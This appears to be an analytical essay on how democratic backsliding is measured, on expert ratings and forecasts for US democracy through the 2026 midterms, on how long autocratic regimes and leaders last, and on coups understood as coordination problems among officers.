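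Little and Meng consider two explanations for the difference. Leaders may have turned to subtler methods that objective indicators miss, or experts may have changed their standards. After years of news about democratic decline, an expert might mark down behaviour that would have attracted little notice in 2005. If many experts do this, their scores will show a global decline, which leads to more gloomy news. Little and Meng think this bias probably explains at least part of the difference. They do not rule out a major decline that only expert judgment can detect, but they argue that existing evidence does not justify claiming there has been one.

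V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the answer depends heavily on how one defines and measures democracy. An index based mainly on election results measures a narrower idea of democracy than one that also covers the courts, the media and civil society. Freedom House's *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* similarly attributed the disagreement to the range of indicators each side used.

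The history of aggrandizement supports this reply. For example, indicators based on election results or killings of journalists would have missed the mass removal of Turkish judges in 2014. But the fact that objective indicators can miss a decline does not show that the experts' standards have stayed the same.

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to combine the two approaches. They used easily observable facts about countries to predict their scores on existing democracy indices. The predicted scores can show how much of the recent decline those facts support. They found some backsliding, but it started later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested. This is probably the best evidence so far that both sides are partly right, although this method, too, would miss a decline that left no trace in the observable facts.

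V-Dem's count of breakdowns may have a similar problem, since Daniel Treisman's model predicted the totals well for three other indices but only about half of V-Dem's. Stricter experts could explain this, as could a real change in how democracies fail that the other indices were slow to detect. The indices also disagreed long before the present wave. Maerz and colleagues checked their 65 breakdowns against Polity and found a match for only 30.

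If experts became more pessimistic, this would affect the count of autocratizing countries more than the measured size of the largest declines. If they lowered every country's score by 0.01 a year, a country where nothing had changed would qualify as autocratizing after ten years. Over the 16 years of Hungary's decline, the same drift would add up to 0.16, about a third of the fall in its score.

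Overly harsh scoring could raise or lower the breakdown rate. False declines in strong democracies would lower it, because those countries would stay well above the line between democracy and autocracy. Harsher scores for countries already near that line would raise it, because some weak democracies would be recorded as autocracies. The 77 percent figure is less likely to be distorted than the 54 percent figure, since many of the declines it counts took place decades before anyone was worried about the current wave.

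## Expert ratings and forecasts for the United States since 2016

V-Dem lists the United States among the democracies now in decline and dates the start of that decline to 2024. In historical models, the country's risk of democratic breakdown is below 0.1 percent a year. In October 2025, however, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance that the country would not be a democracy by 2030.

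Arguments about US democracy often mix ratings with forecasts. A rating is a judgment about how democratic the country is now, and a low rating does not necessarily mean further decline is likely.

### How the ratings work

For V-Dem, several experts answer each question about a country. A statistical model combines their answers, allowing for experts who are stricter or less consistent than others. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) then combines an electoral part, E, with a liberal part, L, which covers the courts, the legislature and civil liberties:

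LDI = 0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL

E is the Electoral Democracy Index raised to the power of 1.585. Half the weight is on the product of the two parts, so good elections add less to a country's score when checks on its executive are weak.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists from Dartmouth and other institutions, asks political scientists at American universities to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) reports the answers 568 of them gave in July 2026.

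Freedom House's analysts award up to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. Polity, which the Center for Systemic Peace maintains, depends on far fewer judgments. Its rating of constraints on the executive can move a country's score by 7 points.

The newest rating, the Century Foundation's Democracy Meter, covers only the United States. *Century's New Democracy Meter Shows America Took an Authoritarian Turn in 2025* presents it as a simpler alternative to global indices that rely on hundreds of questions. The meter scores government institutions, institutions outside government, individual rights and elections.

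| Rating | Scale | Scores for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI | 0 to 1 | 0.85 (2016), 0.73 (2020), 0.79 (2023), 0.75 (2024), 0.57 (2025) |
| Bright Line Watch's experts | 0 to 100 | 61 (October 2020), 67 (November 2024), 53 (April 2025), 54 (September 2025), 57 (February–March 2026), 60 (July 2026) |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 89 (2016), 83 (2020), 81 (2025) |
| Polity | −10 to +10 | 8 (2016), 5 (2020), 8 (2021), 0 (2025) |
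| Century Foundation | 0 to 100 | 79 (2024), 57 (2025) |

### The fall in 2025

The US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Most of the drop came in 2025, when the US fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies, with U.S. Decline “Unprecedented”*, a blog post about V-Dem's findings, reports that only six countries have had larger one-year drops since 2000, five of them through military coups. V-Dem counts 36 larger drops in 25,464 country-years since 1789. A decline of the same size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India.

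The legislature's constraints on the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61. The courts' constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues also cite facts that take little judgment to establish. In 2025, President Donald Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, and Trump fired inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. These facts support the direction of the change, but they don't establish whether it should be 0.18 or half that.

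V-Dem's margin of error for 2025 runs from 0.51 to 0.62, well below the previous year's score of 0.75. The margin allows for disagreement among experts but not for a bias that most of them share.

The other ratings differ on how much changed in 2025. Freedom House's score had already fallen from 93 in 2005, the first year in a Pew Research Center table, to 83 in 2020, and it has changed little since. *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026) gives a Freedom House score of 81 for 2025, and reports a record low of 7.65 out of 10 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. The Century Foundation's score fell by 28 percent in a year, slightly more than V-Dem's.

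Polity's score of 0 is the hardest to defend. It relies on a judgment that the president's authority has become unlimited, but the Supreme Court has ruled against Trump on tariffs and on the removal of a Federal Reserve governor.

Bright Line Watch surveys experts several times a year, so its ratings can show changes that V-Dem's yearly score cannot. By July 2026, the experts' average rating for the United States had recovered half of what it lost between November 2024 and April 2025. The US rating of 60 is close to the experts' recent scores for Poland (63) and Mexico (60) and far below Canada's 88. Bright Line Watch (2026), which surveyed another 492 political scientists that October, describes the same sharp decline and partial recovery.

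### The 2026 midterms

V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the score for 2025 still reflects the 2024 election, which they considered free and fair. They will rate the November 2026 midterms in the next annual release.

Earlier assessments gave reason to expect a poor rating. The day before the vote, CIVICUS's *USA* (2026) described an uneven playing field, with aggressive gerrymandering, error-prone citizenship checks and threats against election officials. *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* (Rakich 2026) had already reported that experts thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result.

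*Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (McFaul, 2026) reports large Democratic victories in the House, the Senate and governors' races, and argues that Trump can no longer succeed in undermining democratic institutions.

The political scientist Frances Lee predicted in September that the midterms would follow normal patterns, that redistricting would not protect Republicans and that most losers would accept defeat. Lee concludes in Sides and Lee (2026), *What the midterm showed about American democracy*, that these predictions were, if anything, too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and Trump, who had said he would accept only "honest" results, accepted them. North Carolina's Republicans had redrawn the state's map to win 11 of its 14 House seats, but Democrats were on course to win 10.

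The midterms are good evidence that voters can still remove the ruling party's candidates, but much weaker evidence about the checks whose scores fell most in V-Dem's data. In *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health for U.S. Democracy*, Brechenmacher (2026) attributes the result largely to high prices and the Iran war, and warns that this combination may not recur. Brechenmacher also notes that elections alone rarely repair an established democracy once it has started to break down.

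The LDI formula leads to a similar conclusion. The electoral index was about 0.74 in 2025, which implies that the liberal part was also about 0.74. If the midterms raised the electoral index by 0.05 and nothing else changed, the LDI would rise by only about 0.04. A new Congress that investigated the executive could raise the liberal part, but most of that effect would appear in the data for 2027.

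### What forecasters expect

*Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible (2025)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected public forecasts on October 8, 2025, including Metaculus's 25 percent. A follow-up, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), found that the figure had fallen to 17 percent by March 5, 2026. The table also includes two older forecasts, from Metaculus' *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy* and Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index*, and a market with unusually clear rules, *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States as a democracy before 2030?*

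| Question | Forecaster and date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "The US won't be a democracy by 2030" | Metaculus, October 8, 2025 | 25% |
| The same question | Metaculus, March 5, 2026 | 17% |
| "Trump in power beyond 2028" | Metaculus, October 8, 2025 | 3% |
| The Economist Intelligence Unit classes the US as a hybrid or authoritarian regime in a report published before 2030 | Prediction market, autumn 2025 | 18% |
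| The US scores below 7 on the same index by 2040 | Metaculus, early 2025 | 30% |
| The US does not remain continuously a liberal democracy until 2030, 2040 or 2050 | Metaculus, early 2025 | 18%, 27%, 40% |

Forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that democracy would end, but only a 3 percent chance that Trump would refuse to leave. Most of the 25 percent must therefore come from scenarios in which elections continue but are no longer fair, or in which a successor takes over.

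In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked its experts which kind of system the United States would have in 2032. On average, they gave a 27 percent chance of unfair elections with weak checks on those in power, and an 8 percent chance that voters would be unable to remove their leaders. But 42 percent of the same experts thought one of these descriptions already fitted the country, so the combined 35 percent should not be read as the risk of a future breakdown.

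Their expectations depended heavily on who won the 2028 presidential election. They expected a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat won, 67 if a Republican won without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if Trump had endorsed the winner.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Few of these forecasts have resolved. One that has is from Vox's predictions for 2026, which gave a 60 percent chance that V-Dem would stop classing the United States as a liberal democracy but still class it as an electoral one. V-Dem did this in March. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Vox's score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would have scored, but one question is too few to judge a forecaster by.

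Forecasts of Bright Line Watch's rating have been too low so far. In September 2025, experts expected it to fall further by 2027, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). The first responses to the next survey averaged 60, which Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) describes as higher than earlier forecasts, and the final average was 58. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus users expected the rating to end the year at 51, while two AI forecasting systems predicted 56.

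Bright Line Watch and Metaculus launched a larger test, the Democracy Threat Index, in December 2025. Its 39 questions cover specific events such as mass pardons of the president's associates or the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. According to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, each question covers a two-year period, and researchers filled in results for earlier years to provide base rates. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still being tracked for 2025–2026 had happened, four of them before the launch.

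The other seven included the five events that Metaculus users had considered most likely. Users had given the remaining two chances of only 13 and 7 percent. The 7 percent question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. A former vice admiral had already met the criteria by filing to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty. Two AI systems noticed this, but most human forecasters did not.

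It is too early to tell from these results whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. Most questions cannot resolve as "no" until the period ends on December 31, 2026, so an early count includes the events that happened and leaves out nearly all those that did not.

One question was whether two or more losing candidates in competitive midterm races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. Metaculus users gave 17 percent in August, and three AI systems gave between 26 and 42 percent. The experts' forecast was 14 percent after Bright Line Watch adjusted it for their past pessimism. According to Sides and Lee, losing candidates had conceded by November 9, although some very close races were still undecided. If the losers of those races also conceded, the lower forecasts would score better.

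### Why the forecasts are so far above the historical estimates

A 25 percent risk over the four and a quarter years to the start of 2030 is about 6.5 percent a year. That is roughly 160 times Daniel Treisman's estimate based on Polity and more than 100,000 times Adam Przeworski's.

Different definitions account for some of the gap. Polity's scores put the United States below the usual threshold for democracy twice, in 2020 and 2025, while V-Dem has classified it as a democracy throughout this period. Przeworski asks whether elections can remove a government, and the midterms suggest they still can. A forecaster who predicted the end of democracy, and counted the loss of liberal democracy as its end, would have been right within months, even though there was no breakdown by V-Dem's definition.

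But forecasters also gave fairly high probabilities when the definition was strict. Traders saw an 18 percent chance that the Economist Intelligence Unit would stop calling the United States a democracy, which would require the country's score to fall from 7.65 to 6 or below.

That price may be too high because betting against the event ties up money for years. A trader who is certain that the event won't happen can stake 82 cents to win 18, but has to wait more than four years for the money. The return is about 5 percent a year, and the trader might earn more by betting on questions that resolve sooner. In the comments on the October 2025 post, a former top trader on Manifold, a site that uses play money, argued that this keeps the prices of unlikely long-term events too high. He or she also objected to vague questions, such as whether Trump's second term would be the end of democracy "as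 we know it". Metaculus users don't stake money, so this delay does not explain their 25 percent.

New evidence could also justify a much higher forecast. Treisman's Polity estimate implies a risk of about 0.17 percent by 2030, and raising that to 25 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 200. The decline V-Dem has recorded might be evidence of nearly that strength if, as Boese and colleagues' results suggest, wealth does little to save a democracy that is already declining. Since most completed declines ended in breakdown, 25 percent could be too low.

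But few of those declines were in rich, long-established democracies. The speed of the fall is not conclusive either, because most comparable falls since 2000 were military coups, which destroy democracy at once. In *The Rapid and “Unprecedented” Collapse of American Democracy* (Abramsky, 2026), Marina Nord of V-Dem says that most successful reversals come within the first few years and that two electoral cycles are usually enough to entrench an autocratic government. If she is right, the ruling party's defeat after only two years is a good reason to lower the 25 percent, but not to anywhere near 0.17.

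### Whether the experts are biased

This argument assumes that the ratings are roughly right. Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*, a conservative critique of Bright Line Watch, argues that the ratings reflect the experts' own politics. It notes that the experts' average fell from 60 to 56 after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some experts may have seen the operation as a president using force without effective checks, but it had no obvious bearing on elections or civil liberties at home.

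Other evidence also suggests a political lean. The experts strongly support statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, which would probably help Democrats. The three recent Supreme Court rulings that most of them considered good for democracy were all defeats for the Trump administration or the Republican Party. Bright Line Watch also acknowledges that its experts' forecasts have tended to be too pessimistic.

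The defenders also have good evidence. In July 2026, the experts' average rating was 60, close to that of Republicans in the general public (59) and well above that of Democrats (50). Eighty-one percent of the experts agreed that US elections were free of pervasive fraud and manipulation, compared with 62 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans. The experts also opposed adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea mainly associated with Democrats.

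Legal experts have reached conclusions similar to those of political scientists. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports that the federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors surveyed considered the rule of law to be at its lowest level in at least a decade. The survey is only a partial check, since lawyers and professors may share some of the political scientists' leanings.

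The main worry in the global dispute over V-Dem's data is that experts' standards drift slowly. Slow drift cannot explain a fall of 0.18 in one year, but a strong reaction to one president could explain part of it. Bias against Trump would fit the experts' forecasts for 2032 better than bias against Republicans in general, because the experts expected only a 5-point difference between a Democrat and a Republican whom Trump had not endorsed. Bias against Trump would also be harder to detect, because an unbiased expert who thought Trump was weakening democracy would give the same answers.

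*American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) reported that political scientists welcomed the midterm results as good for democracy. Experts who simply preferred Democrats would have welcomed them too, so the midterms did not distinguish between the two explanations.

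## How long those who seize power keep it

A monarchy founded in 1925 governed Iran under two shahs until 1979, when a revolution replaced it with the Islamic Republic, which outlived its founder, Ruhollah Khomeini. How long power lasts in Iran depends on whether one measures the rule of one leader, the life of one regime, or the whole period without democracy, which is about a century.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, distinguish how long a leader, a regime and a spell of autocracy last. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. The regime continues if a new leader comes from the same group, but a new regime begins if a different group takes over, even if it is just as autocratic. A spell of autocracy ends only when the country becomes democratic.

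The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, in data covering 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010. Individual autocrats lasted about half as long before they were ousted, according to Archigos, a dataset of how political leaders enter and leave office. The median spell of autocracy was 28 years using Polity's scores and 23 using another dataset. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy. The regime often survived the change, and when it did not, another autocracy usually followed.

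The measured length of a regime depends on how much change counts as a new one. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, split the Iranian shahs' monarchy into three regimes, divided by the 1941 Anglo-Soviet invasion and the 1953 coup. Where their dataset overlaps with that of Geddes and colleagues, they count 925 regimes, including democracies, and Geddes and colleagues count 487, so the average regime in Djuve, Knutsen and Wig's data is about half as long.

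### Durations by type of autocracy

Geddes and colleagues sort most autocracies into four types, according to who controls policy, appointments and the security forces:

- **Military regimes**, in which a group of officers can restrain the leader, broke down at a rate of about 13 percent a year. Their leaders fell even faster, at 16 to 20 percent a year.
- **Personalist regimes**, in which one person has control, usually fell with their leader. Idi Amin's Uganda belongs here, although he was a general, because he shut most of the military out of decisions.
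- **Dominant-party regimes**, which include single-party states, often replaced their leaders without collapsing.
- **Monarchies** broke down at only about 2 percent a year, and monarchs lost their thrones at about 5 percent. There were only 19 monarchies, so these rates are uncertain.

Military and personalist regimes lasted a median of 8 years. Dominant-party regimes and monarchies typically lasted about as long as a whole autocratic spell. A person who seized a state with very few supporters would probably create a personalist regime, so 8 years is a better starting estimate than 14. However, *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that military-led regimes last longer when one person concentrates power.

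### Reading a survival curve

A survival curve shows what share of a group is still in power at each point after taking it. The curve starts at 100 percent and can only fall, more steeply when more of the group are losing power. It crosses 50 percent at the median duration.

Suppose ten dictators take power and rivals oust one in the first year, so the survival curve falls to 90 percent. In the second year, another dies of natural causes. If the curve measures the risk of ouster, his case is censored, which means it leaves the sample without lowering the curve. If rivals then oust one of the remaining eight, the curve falls by an eighth, to 79 percent.

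If the yearly failure rate is constant, the curve follows the formula for cumulative risk. A military regime with a 13 percent failure rate has an 87 percent chance of surviving each year, so its chance of lasting 10 years is 0.87^10, or 25 percent. The chance falls to 1.5 percent for 30 years and about 1 in a million for 100. The table repeats the calculation for other durations. The rates for all regimes and for spells are the constant rates that would produce medians of 14 and 28 years, respectively.

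| What has to last | Yearly failure rate | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of a military regime | 18% | 14% | 0.3% | 1 in 400 million |
| Military regime | 13% | 25% | 1.5% | 1 in a million |
| Any autocratic regime | 4.8% | 61% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Spell of autocracy | 2.4% | 78% | 48% | 8% |
| Monarchy | 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |

The last column is the least reliable, partly because the data cover only 65 years and partly because it assumes that a regime in its fiftieth year is as fragile as a new one. Suppose half of all new regimes have a failure rate of 20 percent a year and the other half 2 percent (invented figures). The average is initially 11 percent, and a forecaster who extrapolated that rate would put the chance of lasting a century at about 1 in 115,000. The true chance for a new regime picked at random is about 1 in 15, several thousand times higher,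 because the survivors are mostly the durable regimes, as with old democracies.

Leaders' records are consistent with a risk of losing power that falls over time. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) studied autocrats in power since 1992, excluding monarchs. Those who had ruled for at least 20 years and were at least 65 stayed in power for a median of 30 years in total. That is about ten more years despite their age, while a typical new autocrat can expect about seven. A leader's risk cannot keep falling, because old age eventually raises it, but a regime has no such natural limit. To claim that AI could make rule permanent is to claim that a regime's yearly risk of losing power could fall almost to zero and stay there.

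A regime's risk of breaking down also depends on the period. Djuve and colleagues, whose data start in 1789, find that 1 to 5 percent of regimes broke down each year from 1880 to the First World War, but about 20 percent did in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. The rate was almost as high just after each world war.

### Coup leaders and leaders who overstay

Leaders who break the rules to gain office often lose it the same way. In Archigos, 51 percent of the leaders who took power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also left irregularly (158 of 308), compared with 14 percent of those who took power by regular means. The regular group includes the leaders of stable democracies, so how leaders came to power does not explain the whole gap.

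Zhu makes a closer comparison, between leaders who took power in coups and leaders who illegitimately extended their terms. Coup leaders lasted an average of 5.6 years after the coup, while overstayers lasted about 11 years after their terms should have ended. After allowing for differences such as income, economic growth and political violence, Zhu estimates that a coup leader's risk of ouster at any given time was 2.23 times an overstayer's.

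In Zhu's survival curves, the median time in power is about 8 years for coup leaders and 23 for overstayers. These medians are much higher than the averages because Zhu treats natural deaths and voluntary departures as censored, so the curves show how long leaders would last if ouster were the only way to lose power.

Some of the gap probably comes from when Zhu starts counting. Xi Jinping took power in 2013 and removed China's presidential term limits in 2018, but his time as an overstayer starts in 2023. By then he had survived ten years, including the early ones when leaders are most vulnerable. A coup leader's time starts on the first day in power, so it includes those early years. Zhu also leaves out anyone who lasted less than six months, which probably excludes more coup leaders than overstayers and makes the gap look smaller.

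Leaders who overstay are also a select group. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie, who found that about a third of leaders reaching the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to evade the limit, and that about half of those failed. Of the 13 autocrats Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, 12 stayed for at least another decade or died in office. Protesters forced out the other, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, in 2011. A leader strong enough to change the constitution might have lasted just as long if there had been no term limit.

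### How autocrats lose power

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* lists 316 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections and planned successions. The cause is clear for 303 of them. The table compares these exits with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures for leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years and left office after the Cold War.

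| How the leader lost power | Unconstitutional exits, 1946–2008 | Leaders of 20 years or more, after the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 68% | 10% |
| Popular uprising or protest | 11% | 24% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 10% | no separate figure |
| Assassination | 7% | no separate figure |
| Foreign intervention | 5% | rare |
| Natural death | excluded | 31% |

Coups, defined as removal by any insider and not only by soldiers, account for about two-thirds of the exits in Svolik's list. Among the long-serving leaders, they account for only one exit in ten, or one in seven excluding natural deaths. Long tenure is probably not the only reason for the lower share. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military regimes, whose leaders fall most often, made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and have since become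 much rarer.

Elections and negotiated rule changes matter more in ending regimes than these figures for leaders suggest. Geddes and colleagues find that most military regimes ended without coercion, while force ended more than 80 percent of personalist regimes and more than 60 percent of dominant-party ones. Personalist leaders have good reason to fight, since 69 percent of those who lost power went into exile, went to prison or died, compared with 37 percent of dominant-party leaders. Nearly three-quarters of the uncoerced endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of the coerced ones.

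A leader's death rarely ends the regime. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* reports on all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. When leaders left office in other ways, those figures were 43 and 32 percent. Even among highly personalized regimes, only 22 percent collapsed when the leader died. The people around a dying dictator have usually chosen to support the regime and will lose their privileges if it falls, so they tend to agree on a successor. When Islam Karimov died in 2016 after 25 years as president of Uzbekistan, his prime minister took over smoothly.

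In *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, Treisman (2011) finds that economic growth helps leaders stay in power, but that richer countries are more likely to become more democratic once their leader falls. Tunisia's income per person roughly doubled under Ben Ali. On Treisman's account, this growth may have prolonged his rule while making another long autocracy after him less likely.

### Threats from allies and threats from the masses

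Svolik argues that every dictator faces the problems of controlling the excluded majority and of sharing power with the allies who make that control possible. He thinks conflict among allies is more important in explaining how leaders fall, because insiders carried out most of the unconstitutional removals.

No court can make a dictator keep an agreement to share power with allies. The allies can only threaten to rebel, usually through a coup, and they cannot be sure a rebellion would succeed. A dictator can therefore take a little more power, perhaps by dismissing a general, and bet that the others will not risk their lives over it. Each time this works, the dictator becomes stronger and a later rebellion less likely to succeed. Eventually the allies may have no credible threat left.

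Svolik calls a ruler who reaches this point an "established autocrat" and a ruler whom allies could still remove a "contested autocrat." Few dictators become established, because most attempts give their allies chances to strike back. Those who succeed are safe from their inner circle but can still lose power in other ways. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, foreign troops overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi.

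This theory explains why a leader's risk might really fall with time, rather than only seeming to fall because weak leaders drop out. It also explains why some autocracies keep politburos and ruling councils with fixed rules. Regular meetings let allies see whether the leader is taking more than the agreed share, so they are less likely to launch a coup over a false suspicion.

The two threats partly overlap, though. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protests endanger leaders partly by making members of the ruling coalition more likely to defect. In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered the security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against protesters, and within three days he was under arrest. Svolik uses this as an example of a threat from the masses, but the uprising succeeded because soldiers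 changed sides. The 11 percent for popular uprisings therefore understates how often the public helps bring down a dictator, and also includes cases in which insiders made the final decision.

### Regimes born in violent revolution

Some regimes have faced little danger from either source for decades. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) analysed all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those founded in violent social revolution, such as the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and Vietnam, were especially durable. Two of the researchers, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, define such revolutions as sustained, ideological and violent mass struggles from below to transform both the state and society.

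*Revolutions and lasting change* (The World, 2020) reports that revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average, compared with 15 for other autocracies. Democracy Paradox (2022) quotes Levitsky and Way's finding that revolutionary regimes' yearly breakdown rate was barely a fifth of the rate for other autocracies. If those rates were constant, revolutionary regimes should last about five times as long as other autocracies, but the reported averages differ by less than a factor of three. The 40-year average is probably too low, because several revolutionary regimes still exist.

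Levitsky and Way attribute this durability to what happens during and soon after the revolution. The fighting destroys independent centres of power that could later organize opposition. Years of shared danger also produce a disciplined ruling party. The revolutionaries build their own army and police, whose commanders are loyal to the party and willing to use force for it. In Svolik's terms, the allies are less likely to rebel, and the masses are less likely to succeed if they do. All the communist regimes that survived into the twenty-first century began in violent revolutions.

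Something other than revolutionary origin may explain why these regimes last so long. Many were communist or had strong ruling parties, and party rule is also associated with durability in Geddes and colleagues' data. In Lachapelle and colleagues' data, revolutionary origin has a correlation of 0.35 with party rule and 0.22 with communism, which is low enough for a statistical model to separate the effects. But strong parties are part of the proposed explanation for why revolutionary regimes last, so controlling for them would hide some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

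It is also hard to tell whether these regimes last because of the social revolution or only because they won a long war. Any movement that wins such a war has already shown that it can hold together and command an army, whether or not it later transforms society. The definition may also favour survivors, because a movement that loses power within weeks has little time to attempt a transformation and may never be counted as a revolutionary regime. There have been few such revolutions, so a handful of very long-lived regimes greatly affects the average. The Khmer Rouge carried out one of the most violent transformations of the twentieth century in Cambodia but lost power in less than four years, when Vietnam invaded.

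## Coup success as a coordination problem, with soldiers and with machines

About half of recorded coup attempts fail, and the side with more weapons does not always win. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh attributes this to officers' expectations of one another. Most officers, Singh argues, want to avoid both fighting their own country's soldiers and ending up on the losing side. Each therefore tries to guess what the others will do and supports whoever seems likely to win.

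Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each participant's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. A coup can succeed because officers expect it to, even if most of them would rather keep the government.

The theory would explain why plotters so often seize a radio or television station early. They want to convince the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact". Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) quotes an interview with Singh about opposition leader Juan Guaidó's attempt to win over Venezuela's army. An officer who hears a national broadcast knows that other officers are hearing it too, but can't tell how many of them have seen a tweet.

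### Ghana and the Soviet Union

Singh compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on about 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, the most detailed evidence comes from seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They thought about who was likely to win and about their responsibility for their soldiers. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes officers who backed the side that was starting to win even though they preferred the other.

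One of the Ghanaian cases only partly fits Singh's theory. In 1967, plotters moved against the country's military government and gained control of the messages reaching the army. The confusion discouraged senior officers from resisting, but mid-ranking officers loyal to the government then confronted and arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that the officers' loyalty mattered more than control of messaging here, which makes the case an odd choice to support the theory.

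The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence. The plotters who removed Mikhail Gorbachev had the support of the most senior officers, while Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance with far fewer forces. Yeltsin's side spread the word that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey and called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

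Besides the messages, the plotters faced barricades that civilians had put up around the building. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) attributes the plotters' retreat to the growing risk of a bloody fight.

### Battles, elections and coordination

Singh's theory competes with two older ones. The first treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. The second treats it as an election among officers, which the plotters win if enough of their colleagues prefer them to the government.

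The Soviet case counts against the battle theory, as does the low number of casualties in most coups. The Ghanaian interviews count against the election theory, as does Hugo Chávez's failed 1992 coup in Venezuela, which had widespread support but, in Singh's view, a garbled message.

But interviews are weak evidence about motives. Singh met officers who convincingly blamed their coup on an elected leader's undemocratic behaviour, then learned that they had begun plotting years earlier. Officers who say they only wanted to prevent bloodshed may be no more reliable.

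In Singh's data, coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports a similar pattern in 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, and other officers in 29 percent. Singh argues that generals succeed more often because they can more easily make a coup look certain to succeed. A general can call a meeting of commanders, announce that everyone has agreed, and rely on each commander's silence to convince the others.

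But Sutton (2016), reviewing the book in *Seizing Power*, points out that generals may control more weapons. The rank statistics therefore don't distinguish the coordination theory from the battle theory. Singh's other main statistical result, that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier ones did, has a similar weakness, because the conditions that helped the earlier coups may still exist.

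Choulis and colleagues ran a more useful test, using the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers in each country from 1979 to 2019. The estimated yearly chance of a coup attempt fell from 3.5 percent at a low level of mechanization to 1.8 percent at a level that only a quarter of the sample exceeded. If coups were battles, more tanks should have made plotters bolder. The researchers suggest that officers are less willing to risk a failure to coordinate when tanks would make it more destructive. Well-equipped officers might also be more content, as the election theory would predict, but the result held after the researchers accounted for military spending. The study covers only coup attempts, not whether they succeed.

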